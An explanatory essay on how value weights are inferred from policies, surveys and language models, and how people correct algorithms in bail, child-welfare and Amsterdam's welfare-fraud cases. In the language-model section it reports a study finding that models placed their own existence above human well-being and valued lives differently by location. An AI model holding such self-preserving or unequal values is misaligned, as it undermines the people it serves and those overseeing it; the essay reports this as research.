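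Officials have ranked people for benefits, school places and organs for decades, and their rankings contain information about the weights they give different people. Suppose a cash grant would improve life in household A by 10 units and in household B by 5. If officials help A first, they may be weighting the two households equally, or even giving A only slightly more than half of B's weight. If they help B first, they are acting as if each unit B gains were worth more than two of A's.

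Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, applied this reasoning to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of about $20 a month. The government had chosen at random which of 506 villages would join in 1998 and which would wait until 2000. By comparing the two groups, the researchers estimated how much each type of household gained in consumption, children's health and school attendance. They then searched for the weights that best explained the government's ranking of 7,767 households, with this formula for the value of helping one household:

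value = w × (b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + b₃g₃ + a)

Here w is the weight on the household, g₁ to g₃ are its gains in the three outcomes, b₁ to b₃ are the weights on those outcomes, and a is the value of receiving the grant regardless of what the grant changes.

The ranking gave indigenous households about 1.8 times the priority of otherwise similar households, which could be mistaken for ethnic favouritism. But indigenous households also gained much more from the money. After accounting for this, the researchers found that the ranking implied a weight on indigenous households about 16 percent lower than on others.

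The researchers repeated the analysis for the revised ranking the government introduced in 2003. In 2023, they also asked 429 Mexican residents how they would prioritise households. The table shows the number by which each characteristic multiplies a household's weight, so 1 means no effect.

| Characteristic | Implied by the 1999 ranking | Implied by the 2003 ranking | Residents' answers in 2023 |
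|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more member | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head of household finished middle school | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Björkegren and colleagues describe the residents' values as similar to those behind the programme. This description fits income, although the survey estimate is imprecise. It fits education less well, since the 1999 ranking implied halving a household's weight if its head had finished middle school, while residents would have reduced it by only 6 percent. Residents also gave more weight to children's health than the ranking implied.

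#### What the analyst has to assume

The result for indigenous households depends on how the analyst measures a gain in consumption. In the main analysis, a 10 percent increase counts the same for every household. If an extra 100 pesos counts the same instead, the implied weight on indigenous households rises above the weight on other households, but it is still much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. Whether 100 pesos matters more to a poor family than to a richer one is partly a value judgment, and the analyst has to make that judgment to infer which values the ranking implies.

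The method must also assume that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but are not themselves reasons to give it priority. The researchers used characteristics such as the number of men over 55 and women aged 20 to 34 in the household. Without this assumption, anyone could explain the entire ranking by saying that officials simply preferred the households at the top.

It's also doubtful that any official held the values in the table. The programme's statisticians first classified households as poor or not by income per person, then found a combination of other characteristics that approximated this classification. The implied weight on indigenous households may be an unnoticed by-product of that approximation.

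#### Copying past weights

An algorithm could take the weights from an old ranking and apply them to new applicants, but someone would have to decide that the old weights are worth keeping, which is a value judgment. In Mexico, they would also have to choose between the 1999 and 2003 rankings, which imply opposite answers about indigenous households.

Officials can use the same calculation to question old weights instead of copying them. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026), the researchers' explanation of their work for a general audience, calls this a value audit. For example, a charity could audit a proposed rule for allocating vaccines and present the results at a public hearing.

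An audit can reveal differences that don't show up in average outcomes. Björkegren and colleagues calculated that a ranking based on the residents' values would have raised average consumption by about 1.4 percent and cut children's average sick days from 0.645 to 0.634 a month. These changes are small, but the ranking would have given indigenous households far higher priority. They also found that a government interested only in school attendance should have favoured richer households. Few people who say that education matters most would expect that, and some might change their weights if they knew.

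### Why behaviour doesn't separate goals from mistakes

Inferring weights from decisions can confuse people's mistakes with their values. For example, if Mexican officials wrongly believed that indigenous households would gain no more than others, they may have meant to favour those households.

The problem is just as serious for one person. Suppose the patient with a 33 percent risk of readmission refuses a nurse's visit. If she knows her risk, the threshold formula implies that she considers missing a needed visit at most about twice as bad as having an unnecessary one. But if she believes her risk is one in fifty, she could consider it up to 49 times as bad and still refuse. An algorithm that assumes she knows her risk will infer that she cares a great deal about her privacy, when she may just be too optimistic about her health.

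In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this difficulty is general. They describe a person as a goal, which assigns a number to each possible action, and a planner, which includes all of the person's biases and errors. The planner turns the goal into actions, which are all that an observer sees.

A person's actions aren't enough to identify their goals and weights. Suppose a hospital manager has one nurse free each afternoon and must choose between sending the nurse to a frail patient who lives far away or a healthier one nearby. She always chooses the nearby patient. Each row of the table gives an explanation that fits her choices perfectly.

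| Value of the nearby visit | Value of the distant visit | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes the best option |
| −1 | 0 | She takes the worst option |
| 0 | 0 | She goes by habit, whatever her goal |

An algorithm designed to help the nurse achieve her goal should send her to the nearby patient if the top row is true and to the distant patient if the middle row is. Watching her for another ten years would not show which row is true, because every row predicts the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any pattern of behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal.

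An algorithm that prefers the simplest explanation still can't tell a goal from its opposite, so it can't rule out the middle row, even though that row seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Turning the top row's program into the middle row's takes very little extra code, because the program only has to reverse the sign of the goal and then reverse the planner.

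A preference for simple explanations even favours some useless ones. A program for any explanation of the manager's behaviour can also compute that behaviour. With a few more lines, it can define her goal as doing exactly what she does. That explanation is always close to the simplest possible, and it implies that she never makes a mistake.

Most people would give a more complicated explanation, perhaps that the manager wants to help the frailest patients but overestimates how long the journey takes. A program that fully stated this explanation would have to specify how large her error is and when it occurs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations generally need such detail, but they present this as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

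Goals may still be knowable despite this result. People infer one another's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One might be that people rarely choose the worst option when the choice is easy, which would eliminate the middle row. Björkegren and colleagues make such assumptions when they require every household's weight to be positive and treat departures from the predicted ranking as random errors.

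Some of these assumptions are so widely shared that builders can adopt them without much argument. Others are disputed. For example, people disagree about whether a patient who refuses help is making a mistake or acting on a preference. Builders can avoid the question by having the algorithm only imitate the manager, but then it will repeat her errors. For it to do better than she does, someone has to decide which of her choices count as errors.

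### Asking people what they want

Asking people what they value, which seems easier than inferring it from what they do, still requires the analyst to assume that they are sincere and know what they value, because answers are also behaviour. A simple test of whether people know what they value is whether they give the same answer twice.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions came up in every session, with the order of the patients and facts changed so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

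On easy questions, people gave the same answer at least 99 percent of the time. The larger study also included three hard questions. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. On questions like this one, participants departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to each of the six repeated questions.

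These percentages understate the problem for anyone who surveys people only once. If someone chooses patient A on 86 percent of occasions, their answers on two different days will differ about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with eight facts about each patient and analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. They were least consistent when each patient was better on some facts. This is a problem for an algorithm, because close choices give the most information about weights. Anyone would prefer a patient who is better on every count, so that choice doesn't show how much a year of waiting matters compared with a year of life.

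Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistent answers. In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' studies, participants took longer over unusual answers than over their usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on the question above. Some may have been indifferent between two patients with nearly equal claims. Someone who is indifferent can answer differently every day without changing their values, although the result still matters to the patients.

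#### Changes in the weights

Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people's underlying weights had changed, by training a separate model on each session and comparing the models' answers to every possible question. In the larger study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80 percent of questions, while models of different people agreed on 73 percent. The models of different people were trained on all their sessions and so had more data, which means the small gap doesn't show that people agree with themselves hardly more than with strangers. Even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed only 89 percent of the time, so more than half of the disagreement within one person could come from learning from too few answers.

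Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied more and more on the one fact they considered most important, while others kept using many facts but changed how much each one counted. An algorithm trained on the least stable participants made errors more often than one trained on the most stable. With the method most affected, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse over time.

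When a participant's answers change, it is hard to decide which ones an algorithm should learn from. Suppose she begins by considering eight facts and ends by looking mainly at one. Her later answers are better if she has worked out what she really thinks, but worse if she has become tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that we can't tell which happened from her choices alone, and suggest collecting people's reasons too. Someone would still have to decide which reasons for a change are good ones.

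These studies are limited evidence about real allocation because the participants were members of the public making imaginary choices over a couple of weeks, and doctors or patients might answer differently. The instability of people's answers also gives algorithms one advantage, since a model that combines many of a person's answers could represent her values better than a single answer she gives on a bad day. If she has a settled view and chooses patient A 86 percent of the time, the majority of five independent answers will match her usual choice about 98 percent of the time.

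### Combining the values of people who disagree

Even if each person always gave the same answer to the same question, an algorithm would still have to combine the views of people who disagree. In the kidney question above, participants chose patient A 52.9 percent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues warn that such a narrow majority means little when individuals change their answers so often, and that pooling answers can also override the views of minorities.

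Different ways of combining the same views can produce different winners. Suppose 100 people rank the three goals that the British health service considered for sharing out livers: need, utility and benefit.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Need | Benefit | Utility |
| 35 | Utility | Benefit | Need |
| 25 | Benefit | Utility | Need |

If the goal with the most first choices wins, the service should follow need. If the two leading goals go to a run-off, the 25 supporters of benefit switch to utility, which beats need by 60 to 40. If the goals are compared in pairs, benefit wins, because it beats need by 60 to 40 and utility by 65 to 35. The table already gives the complete preferences of all 100 people, so a larger survey wouldn't help, and somebody has to choose the voting rule.

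The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of conditions that each seem reasonable. One condition is that the collective ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Asking people how strongly they feel provides more information, but somebody then has to decide how to compare the strength of one person's feelings with another's.

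Averaging people's weights also means choosing a rule for combining them. If half the public would give urgency 90 percent of the weight and half would give it 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, which nobody wants. In the Mexican survey, Björkegren and colleagues used the median answer to limit the influence of extreme ones. This sensibly guards against careless answers, but it also reduces the influence of people who sincerely hold unusual views. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about training AI systems on average human ratings. Raters may disagree because of differences in expertise, culture or values, and an average doesn't show why they disagreed.

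### Trade-offs already inside language models

A language model may have acquired weights before anyone asks it to use them. If a hospital asks it to rank patients without giving it any weights, it will still produce a ranking.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure such weights. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which event they would prefer in each of many pairs, and switched the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first. A model "prefers" an event here only in the sense that it picks that event more often.

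They gave each event a utility, a number for how good it is by the model's choices. Since the choices varied, they treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks event x over event y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x about 84 percent of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more nearly the model behaves as if it had one consistent set of values.

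The fit improved as models became larger. The largest ones picked x over y, y over z and then z over x less than 1 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also report alarming cases where models placed their own existence above human well-being. *Institutional AI* (2026), which summarises this research, adds that models valued human lives differently depending on where people lived. It also describes an earlier study in which Takemoto gave language models dilemmas about self-driving cars. The models mostly agreed with people that it is better to save humans than pets and many lives than few, but their choices were more uncompromising than people's.

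#### How consistent the values are

Other researchers have begun to apply the method to particular subjects, as in *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), so it matters whether utilities fitted to one set of choices can predict new ones. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by changing the events slightly. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

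They used 100 of the original events and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. In an invented example, a village clinic opens one day a month in the worst version and every day, with a full staff, in the best. They had each model choose between each version and each of 30 other events, 20 times per pair. A model passed the comparison with one of these 30 events if the share of times it picked the clinic never fell as the clinic improved. The table shows the share of these comparisons that three OpenAI models passed.

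| Model | Without reasoning before answering | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3 percent | 58.2 percent |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 percent | 74.3 percent |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3 percent | 58.6 percent |

Reasoning helped every model and mattered more than size. The largest model did worse than the middle one, so consistency did not simply grow with size.

The test is strict, because a model fails if it picks an improved version 9 times out of 20 after picking the previous one 10 times. Many people would probably fail it too, since they often change their choices about kidneys. But a model that always picks the clinic passes, even if it ignores the improvements. Ajavi and colleagues therefore used further measures to check for small dips and for models that didn't respond to the changes. Their results are compatible with the earlier study, which found that circular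 choices were rare, because a model can rank a fixed list of events consistently and still respond erratically when the details change. In practice the details do change, since no two patients are alike.

#### Where the values come from

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a theory of how polite speakers balance competing aims to track how this balance changed in open-source models as they learned from feedback. The largest changes came early in training. The choice of original model and the text it had learned from had lasting effects, greater than those of the feedback data or the training method. A company that adjusts a model with its own feedback may therefore keep many trade-offs that the company did not choose.

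Developers can change these values deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizen assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations it wasn't trained on. This is good evidence that a model can learn a given set of values. But people still had to decide whom the assembly should represent and how to combine its members' views, and the retraining carried out those decisions.

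### Could an algorithm weigh values better than people?

The argument from values understates the case for letting algorithms help with value judgments. In 2025, the psychologist Danica Dillion and her colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. A year earlier, Michael Henry Tessler and other researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, used a language model to write statements that groups with divided opinions could support. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those written by human mediators.

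High ratings don't prove that advice is right, since people may be rating how well it is written or how closely it matches what they already thought. Human advisers can be popular for the same reasons, but people don't treat human advice as worthless because of that. The group statements raise fewer doubts, because the model proposed the wording and the participants decided whether to accept it as an expression of their views.

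Developers can also train a model to follow written principles, such as "protect patients' privacy", which anyone can read and criticise. Zhou and colleagues consider this an improvement, but point out that somebody still has to interpret the principles, resolve conflicts between them and revise them after failures. A model may do much of the interpreting well, but when privacy conflicts with a patient's safety, its interpretation will determine how much weight each gets, even though the written rule doesn't mention weights.

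It's hard to say what would count as weighing values better, because there is no record of correct answers, but some tests are reasonable. A system could be more consistent than people, know more of the relevant facts, or notice affected people whom a committee had forgotten. After hearing its reasons, people might also agree that it was right more often than they agree with each other. A system could pass all of these tests, and the standard set by human judges is not very high. Yao (2026) accepts in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that they can be tired, biased, uninformed or corrupt.

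#### Competence and authority

Being good at a decision doesn't give anyone the right to make it. Suppose a system predicts with 95 percent accuracy whether a patient would accept a nurse's visit, and staff can test its predictions by asking patients. Each prediction is evidence about what a patient would decide. If she is unconscious and has no relatives, it may be the best available guide to her wishes. If she is awake, the hospital should still ask her, even though she may give a different answer tomorrow.

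Yao imagines an AI system that carries out every task flawlessly once people have set its goals. Such a system could still lack the authority to decide which goals should govern or whose interests count. The example shows that flawless execution and authority are different. But Yao defines the system as lacking authority, so it would take further argument to show that a system could never have it.

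One argument for having people set the weights is accountability. Someone who loses a place on a waiting list should be able to find out why the rule gives so much weight to distance, challenge it and get an answer from a person who can change it. A system can produce reasons, but patients can't vote it out of office or make it bear the consequences of a bad decision. The officials who adopted the system can take the blame instead, but only if they understand it well enough to defend the weights. Yao gives the example of a public agency that sends an applicant a clear and correct decision, but nobody the applicant can reach can explain why the rule is written as it is.

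Consent provides a different argument for letting people set the weights. A competent adult may refuse an operation that almost every doctor would recommend, and her right to refuse doesn't depend on being the best judge of her own interests. This is a strong reason to let patients set personal weights, such as how much they dread having strangers in their homes. The argument is weaker for scarce organs, because patients competing for the same liver can't each choose the weights that apply to all of them. For shared rules, the most anyone can expect is that the public has authorised whoever sets them and can withdraw that authority.

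The argument from pluralism is that reasonable people rank values differently, so calling one system's weights better means taking sides. A devout patient and a secular one may disagree about whether another month of life is worth the suffering, and neither has made a mistake that more intelligence would correct. But pluralism doesn't make all weights equally good. Nearly everyone would reject a rule that ignored some patients by accident. If a system found and corrected such errors, people with very different values could agree that it had improved the rule.

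If a system's weights would save more lives without making anything else worse by anyone's standards, people who reject them to keep control will cause avoidable deaths. The arguments from accountability, consent and pluralism don't require people to reject the weights, because officials can adopt a recommendation that they didn't devise.

Yao compares AI to representative democracy, in which citizens let others write their laws but keep the means to criticise and replace them. The comparison supports more delegation than the argument from values seems to allow. If the public can authorise a committee to set the weights for allocating organs, it could also authorise an AI system to set them, with a fixed term and a right of appeal. Keeping the weights separate from the predictions would help, as Gans recommends for organisations whose aims are disputed or likely to change.

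A hospital could try this on a small scale by having a system propose a new visiting threshold each month and publish the ratio of harms it implies, with a panel of patients and staff able to overrule the proposal. Yao's main worry would then apply to the panel. If the proposals were nearly always good, panel members would have little reason to study them, and after a few years they might no longer know enough to recognise a bad one.

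## How well people do the part left to them

When an organisation uses a predictive algorithm, people set its goals and weights beforehand, correct its output in individual cases, and review its results afterwards. At the hospital, the board decides that a missed readmission is nine times as bad as a wasted visit. A nurse adds a patient whom the algorithm ranked low to the visit list. A year later, an auditor checks who got visits and who was readmitted.

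People can do one of these jobs well and another badly. The nurse may correct predictions well even though the board chose the wrong target, and the auditor could miss the board's mistake by checking only patients who got visits. Researchers have studied corrections to single cases the most, because they can often compare each correction with what happened next.

### Do people and AI do better together?

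*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The experiments used different units, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average score in one group is higher than about 74 percent of the scores in the other.

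| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people did better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with the AI than alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In over 95 percent of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. They cite a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. When the same study asked people to identify birds, the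 AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with its advice.

For a yes-or-no question like the one about reviews, overrides change the accuracy by

share of answers overridden × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1)

If people overrode a fifth of the AI's answers, a fall in accuracy from 73 to 69 percent means that 40 percent of their overrides were right. Random overrides would have been right only 27 percent of the time, so these people knew something useful, but not enough to justify overriding so often.

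Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person added anything. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

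The experiments may also underestimate what people can learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. A typical participant attended one session, answered about 30 questions without any practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), while without feedback they did slightly worse (−0.17), though the data are also compatible with no difference in either case. Explanations of the AI's answers seemed to help when people also got feedback and to do harm when they didn't. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so its effect remains uncertain.

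### Bail judges

The results of experiments with hotel reviews may not apply to professionals making serious decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges decided whether to release a defendant before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime) and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

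A judge may override the algorithm because she predicts the risk differently, or because she will accept more risk to keep people out of jail. The first reason is an expert estimate and the second is a value judgment. To separate them, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 90 percent of defendants, and 16 percent of those commit misconduct. If releasing the 90 percent with the lowest risk scores would have led to a misconduct rate of 14 percent, she predicted less well than the algorithm. If she had differed from the algorithm only in accepting more risk, she would have released those same defendants, and the two rates would have been equal.

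Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done, so the researchers had to estimate the algorithm's rate:

1. They took all the defendants below a certain risk score, whom the algorithm would have released.
2. They plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. Judges got their cases more or less at random, so the defendants were similar from judge to judge.
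3. They extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released the whole group. That judge's misconduct rate is the algorithm's rate.
4. They repeated this for other risk scores, to match the release rates of all 62 judges.

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Around 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

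The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They were no more experienced than the others, but were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

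Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify the best individual judges, which makes it hard to let only those judges override. The results might differ in a court where judges learn more about each case. These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to discover an unusual fact like Meehl's broken leg.

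The study also doesn't show that the judges released too many or too few people, because it held each judge's release rate fixed. A judge who predicts badly might still have a reasonable view of how much misconduct justifies keeping people in jail.

Whoever sets the algorithm's recommendations also influences that balance. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. One explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge expects if a release goes wrong, which may be more when the judge released someone against advice.

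Public scrutiny doesn't seem to make judges better at using the advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Soon afterwards they followed them about as often as usual again, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### Call workers who saw the wrong scores

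People did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, even though a computer error gave them some false information. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the family's public records. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the software had wrongly entered zeros for some facts about families, so some scores were too low and others too high.

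*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. The workers clearly used the tool. They still investigated about 45 percent of calls overall, but the rate for families in the highest-risk category rose from 58 to 71 percent.

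The workers also resisted many of the wrong scores, though they were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. When the screen showed that an investigation was mandatory, they investigated 66 percent of the time, but only 57 percent of the time if the correct score would not have required one.

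The corrected score is also only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it isn't necessarily right. But the investigators' later decisions give some support to the decisions that agreed with it. Among the families they investigated with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low and to only 15 percent of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the caller's account and look up the correct records themselves. The workers had also learned the job before there was a score. New staff, who have always had a score, might therefore be worse at noticing errors. However, a follow-up study, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated better.

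The two studies are compatible because they tested different abilities. The call workers had to notice that a tool had broken down, and the correct facts were on another screen. The judges had to improve on a tool that was working normally. People may be useful for catching breakdowns even if most of their everyday corrections do harm.

### Newer studies of child protection

Later research suggests that staff often ignore scores that disagree with them. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams could see a risk score after their initial discussion. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

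Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own view and dismissed those in the middle of the range. One called a score of 12 "a very neutral number". When a high or low score contradicted them, they usually looked for reasons why the algorithm was wrong. Some of the reasons were good. For example, the score left out the new report and the fact that a social worker was already helping the family. But nobody questioned a score that matched the team's view, though such a score can also be misleading if a relevant fact is missing from it. The study didn't follow the children, so it can't show how often the caseworkers were right.

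Trials that did follow outcomes are more encouraging. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) randomly varied whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a score alongside the usual records, across 4,752 referrals over 14 months. With the score, more of the children at highest risk received services or went into foster care, and little changed for the others. There were fewer new reports of maltreatment, and no sign that racial disparities widened. An earlier experiment with 4,681 cases, *Better Together?* (2025), also found that teams did better with a score, though they didn't follow it mechanically.

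These trials compare people who have a score with people who don't, so they are good evidence for giving staff a score, but they don't show that staff improve on it. SODAS's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions in Multistage Systems* (2026), the abstract of a lecture by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, describes a study that compares staff with an algorithm. In Michigan, the staff who decided which allegations to investigate did much worse than an equally selective algorithm. The investigators who then decided whether to open a case did about as well as the algorithm, and the best of them used information they had gathered during the investigation.

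Staff in a trial may also behave differently than they would if they saw a score in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a Wisconsin trial in which one judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore the scores in such a trial but use them if every case had one.

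Overrides therefore seem most likely to help when the person has a relevant fact the algorithm lacks and has had some chance to learn how much such facts matter. The hospital could ask nurses to record the reason for each override, then check a month later whether the patient came back. If overrides based on new facts about a patient's home were usually right and those based on a general impression were not, the hospital could continue to allow the first kind and discourage the second.

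### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Goal-setting is harder to evaluate, because no later event proves a goal right or wrong. In one unusually well-documented case, officials in Amsterdam took great care over an algorithm's goals. The city's caseworkers decide which welfare applications to investigate, and more than half of the investigations find nothing wrong. An investigation can delay payments, and staff may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. In 2019, the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to choose the applications instead.

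Most of this account comes from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors. They hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from repaying money they should not have received. The algorithm learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The final version left out age, gender and nationality.

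The city also defined fairness as innocent applicants from different groups being equally likely to be investigated. This was defensible, since false alarms harm innocent applicants. But the dispute over COMPAS showed that equal false-positive rates can conflict with making a flag equally reliable for every group.

#### The residents' objections

In late 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, the council told the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and that analysing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the council also objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control.

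The objection about proportionality has some force. If 3 percent of applicants commit fraud, a tool that correctly classifies 90 percent of honest applicants and 90 percent of dishonest ones would flag about 12 percent of all applicants, and only about 22 percent of those flagged would be guilty. But Smart Check also looked for serious errors, which are more common than fraud.

The city followed the residents' advice on how to build the algorithm, removing age and other disputed variables, but went ahead even though they had advised against building it. Project manager Paul de Koning thought the council would never have approved, because its members feared another scandal. A national algorithm had contributed to false accusations of fraud against nearly 35,000 parents, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

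#### The tests and the pilot

The first version, tested in May 2022, was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

The data scientists then gave less weight in training to past cases of non-Western applicants with serious errors, and more weight to similar cases of Western applicants. In new tests, the algorithm was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and it was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers.

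In the spring of 2023, the city began a pilot with almost 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the other direction, with Dutch people and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. Pulitzer Center reports that the algorithm also flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at choosing whom to flag. The city, however, reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the algorithm appeared to perform better, with fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

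Sampling error could explain why it was inconclusive. Suppose a pilot includes 400 honest applicants from each of two groups, and the algorithm wrongly flags about 10 percent of each group. The difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the city could easily miss a real difference, such as 10 percent against 12 percent, or see one that didn't exist. Dividing the groups further, to check on migrant women, for example, would make the standard error larger. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that bias against such subgroups would be hard to detect.

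In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be sure that the algorithm didn't discriminate. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. The city council later endorsed his decision.

#### What careful goal-setting achieved

The city could tell that the pilot had not met its standard for fairness because it had defined that standard in advance and had measured its caseworkers too. Few organisations do either. But defining fairness clearly didn't enable the algorithm to achieve it, and the algorithm's success in tests on old data didn't last when new people applied.

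The city also never fully debated whether it should profile welfare applicants at all. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, said councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, after years of work. She thought the many protocols had obscured political questions such as what counts as bias and what kind of profiling is justified. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. No test of Smart Check could have shown which of these two goals was better.

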